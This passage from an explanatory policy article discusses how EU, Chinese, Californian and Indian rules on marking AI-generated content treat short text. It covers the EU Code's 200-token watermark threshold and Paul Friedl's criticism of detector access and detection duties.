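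These duties do not cover the situations in which people want a detector. The chatbot rule applies when someone deals with an AI system directly, so it does not help the recipient of a scam that a fraudster generated and sent. The labelling rule leaves out private messages, personal use and text that a responsible editor has reviewed. Authorities would also need other evidence, such as a company's records or a witness, to prove that an unlabelled short post came from AI.

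Watermarks may still help with long text such as news articles, reports and essays, where detection rates are higher and a single text can have large consequences. But much of the harm people fear from AI text, including fake reviews, astroturfing and scams, comes in short pieces. For those, an account's history or a sender's identity is usually more useful than a watermark.

Paul Friedl makes a broader criticism in *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). He objects to the idea that one technical duty on providers can deal with deepfakes, scams and content moderation alike, rather than to the 200-token line in particular. He would prefer a permanent forum, led by regulators, in which providers, platforms and researchers have to work together on each problem. Short text is a good example of his point, because a phone company trying to stop scams and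 a platform looking for astroturfing need different evidence, and neither can get much of it from an AI provider's watermark.

Friedl also warns of a "detection dilemma", in which giving more people access to a detector makes the detector easier to evade. He therefore criticises the Code for opening image, audio and video detectors to everyone. It allows the staggered access he favours only for text watermarks. His argument that the Code undervalues forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI rather than a watermark, is less convincing for short text. These detectors may be the only option against someone who avoids watermarks, but they caught very few tweets from a privately fine-tuned model when held to a low false-positive rate.

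### China, California and India

Other jurisdictions have avoided the problem of short text by requiring visible labels or by leaving text out.

| Jurisdiction | Does the marking rule cover text? | Treatment of short text |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | The Code requires no watermark below 200 tokens |
| China | Yes | Visible notice, with no minimum length |
| California | No | Not covered |
| India | No | Not covered |

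China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible notice in AI-generated text or beside it on the screen, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. They encourage but do not require digital watermarks. Friedl notes that China also places duties on platforms and users, which the EU's marking rule does not. A visible notice is as clear on a one-line reply as on an essay, but a user can easily lose it by copying only the reply.

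As passed in 2024, California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, so it does not require a chatbot's text to be marked at any length. The state's new transparency rules took effect in the same week as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. India's February 2026 amendments to its rules for online platforms also define synthetic content as audio, visual or audiovisual material. Their labelling duty therefore does not cover an AI-written comment, though it could cover a synthetic voice message reading out the same words.

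Of these four jurisdictions, only the EU has led providers to hide a statistical mark in plain text. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region.
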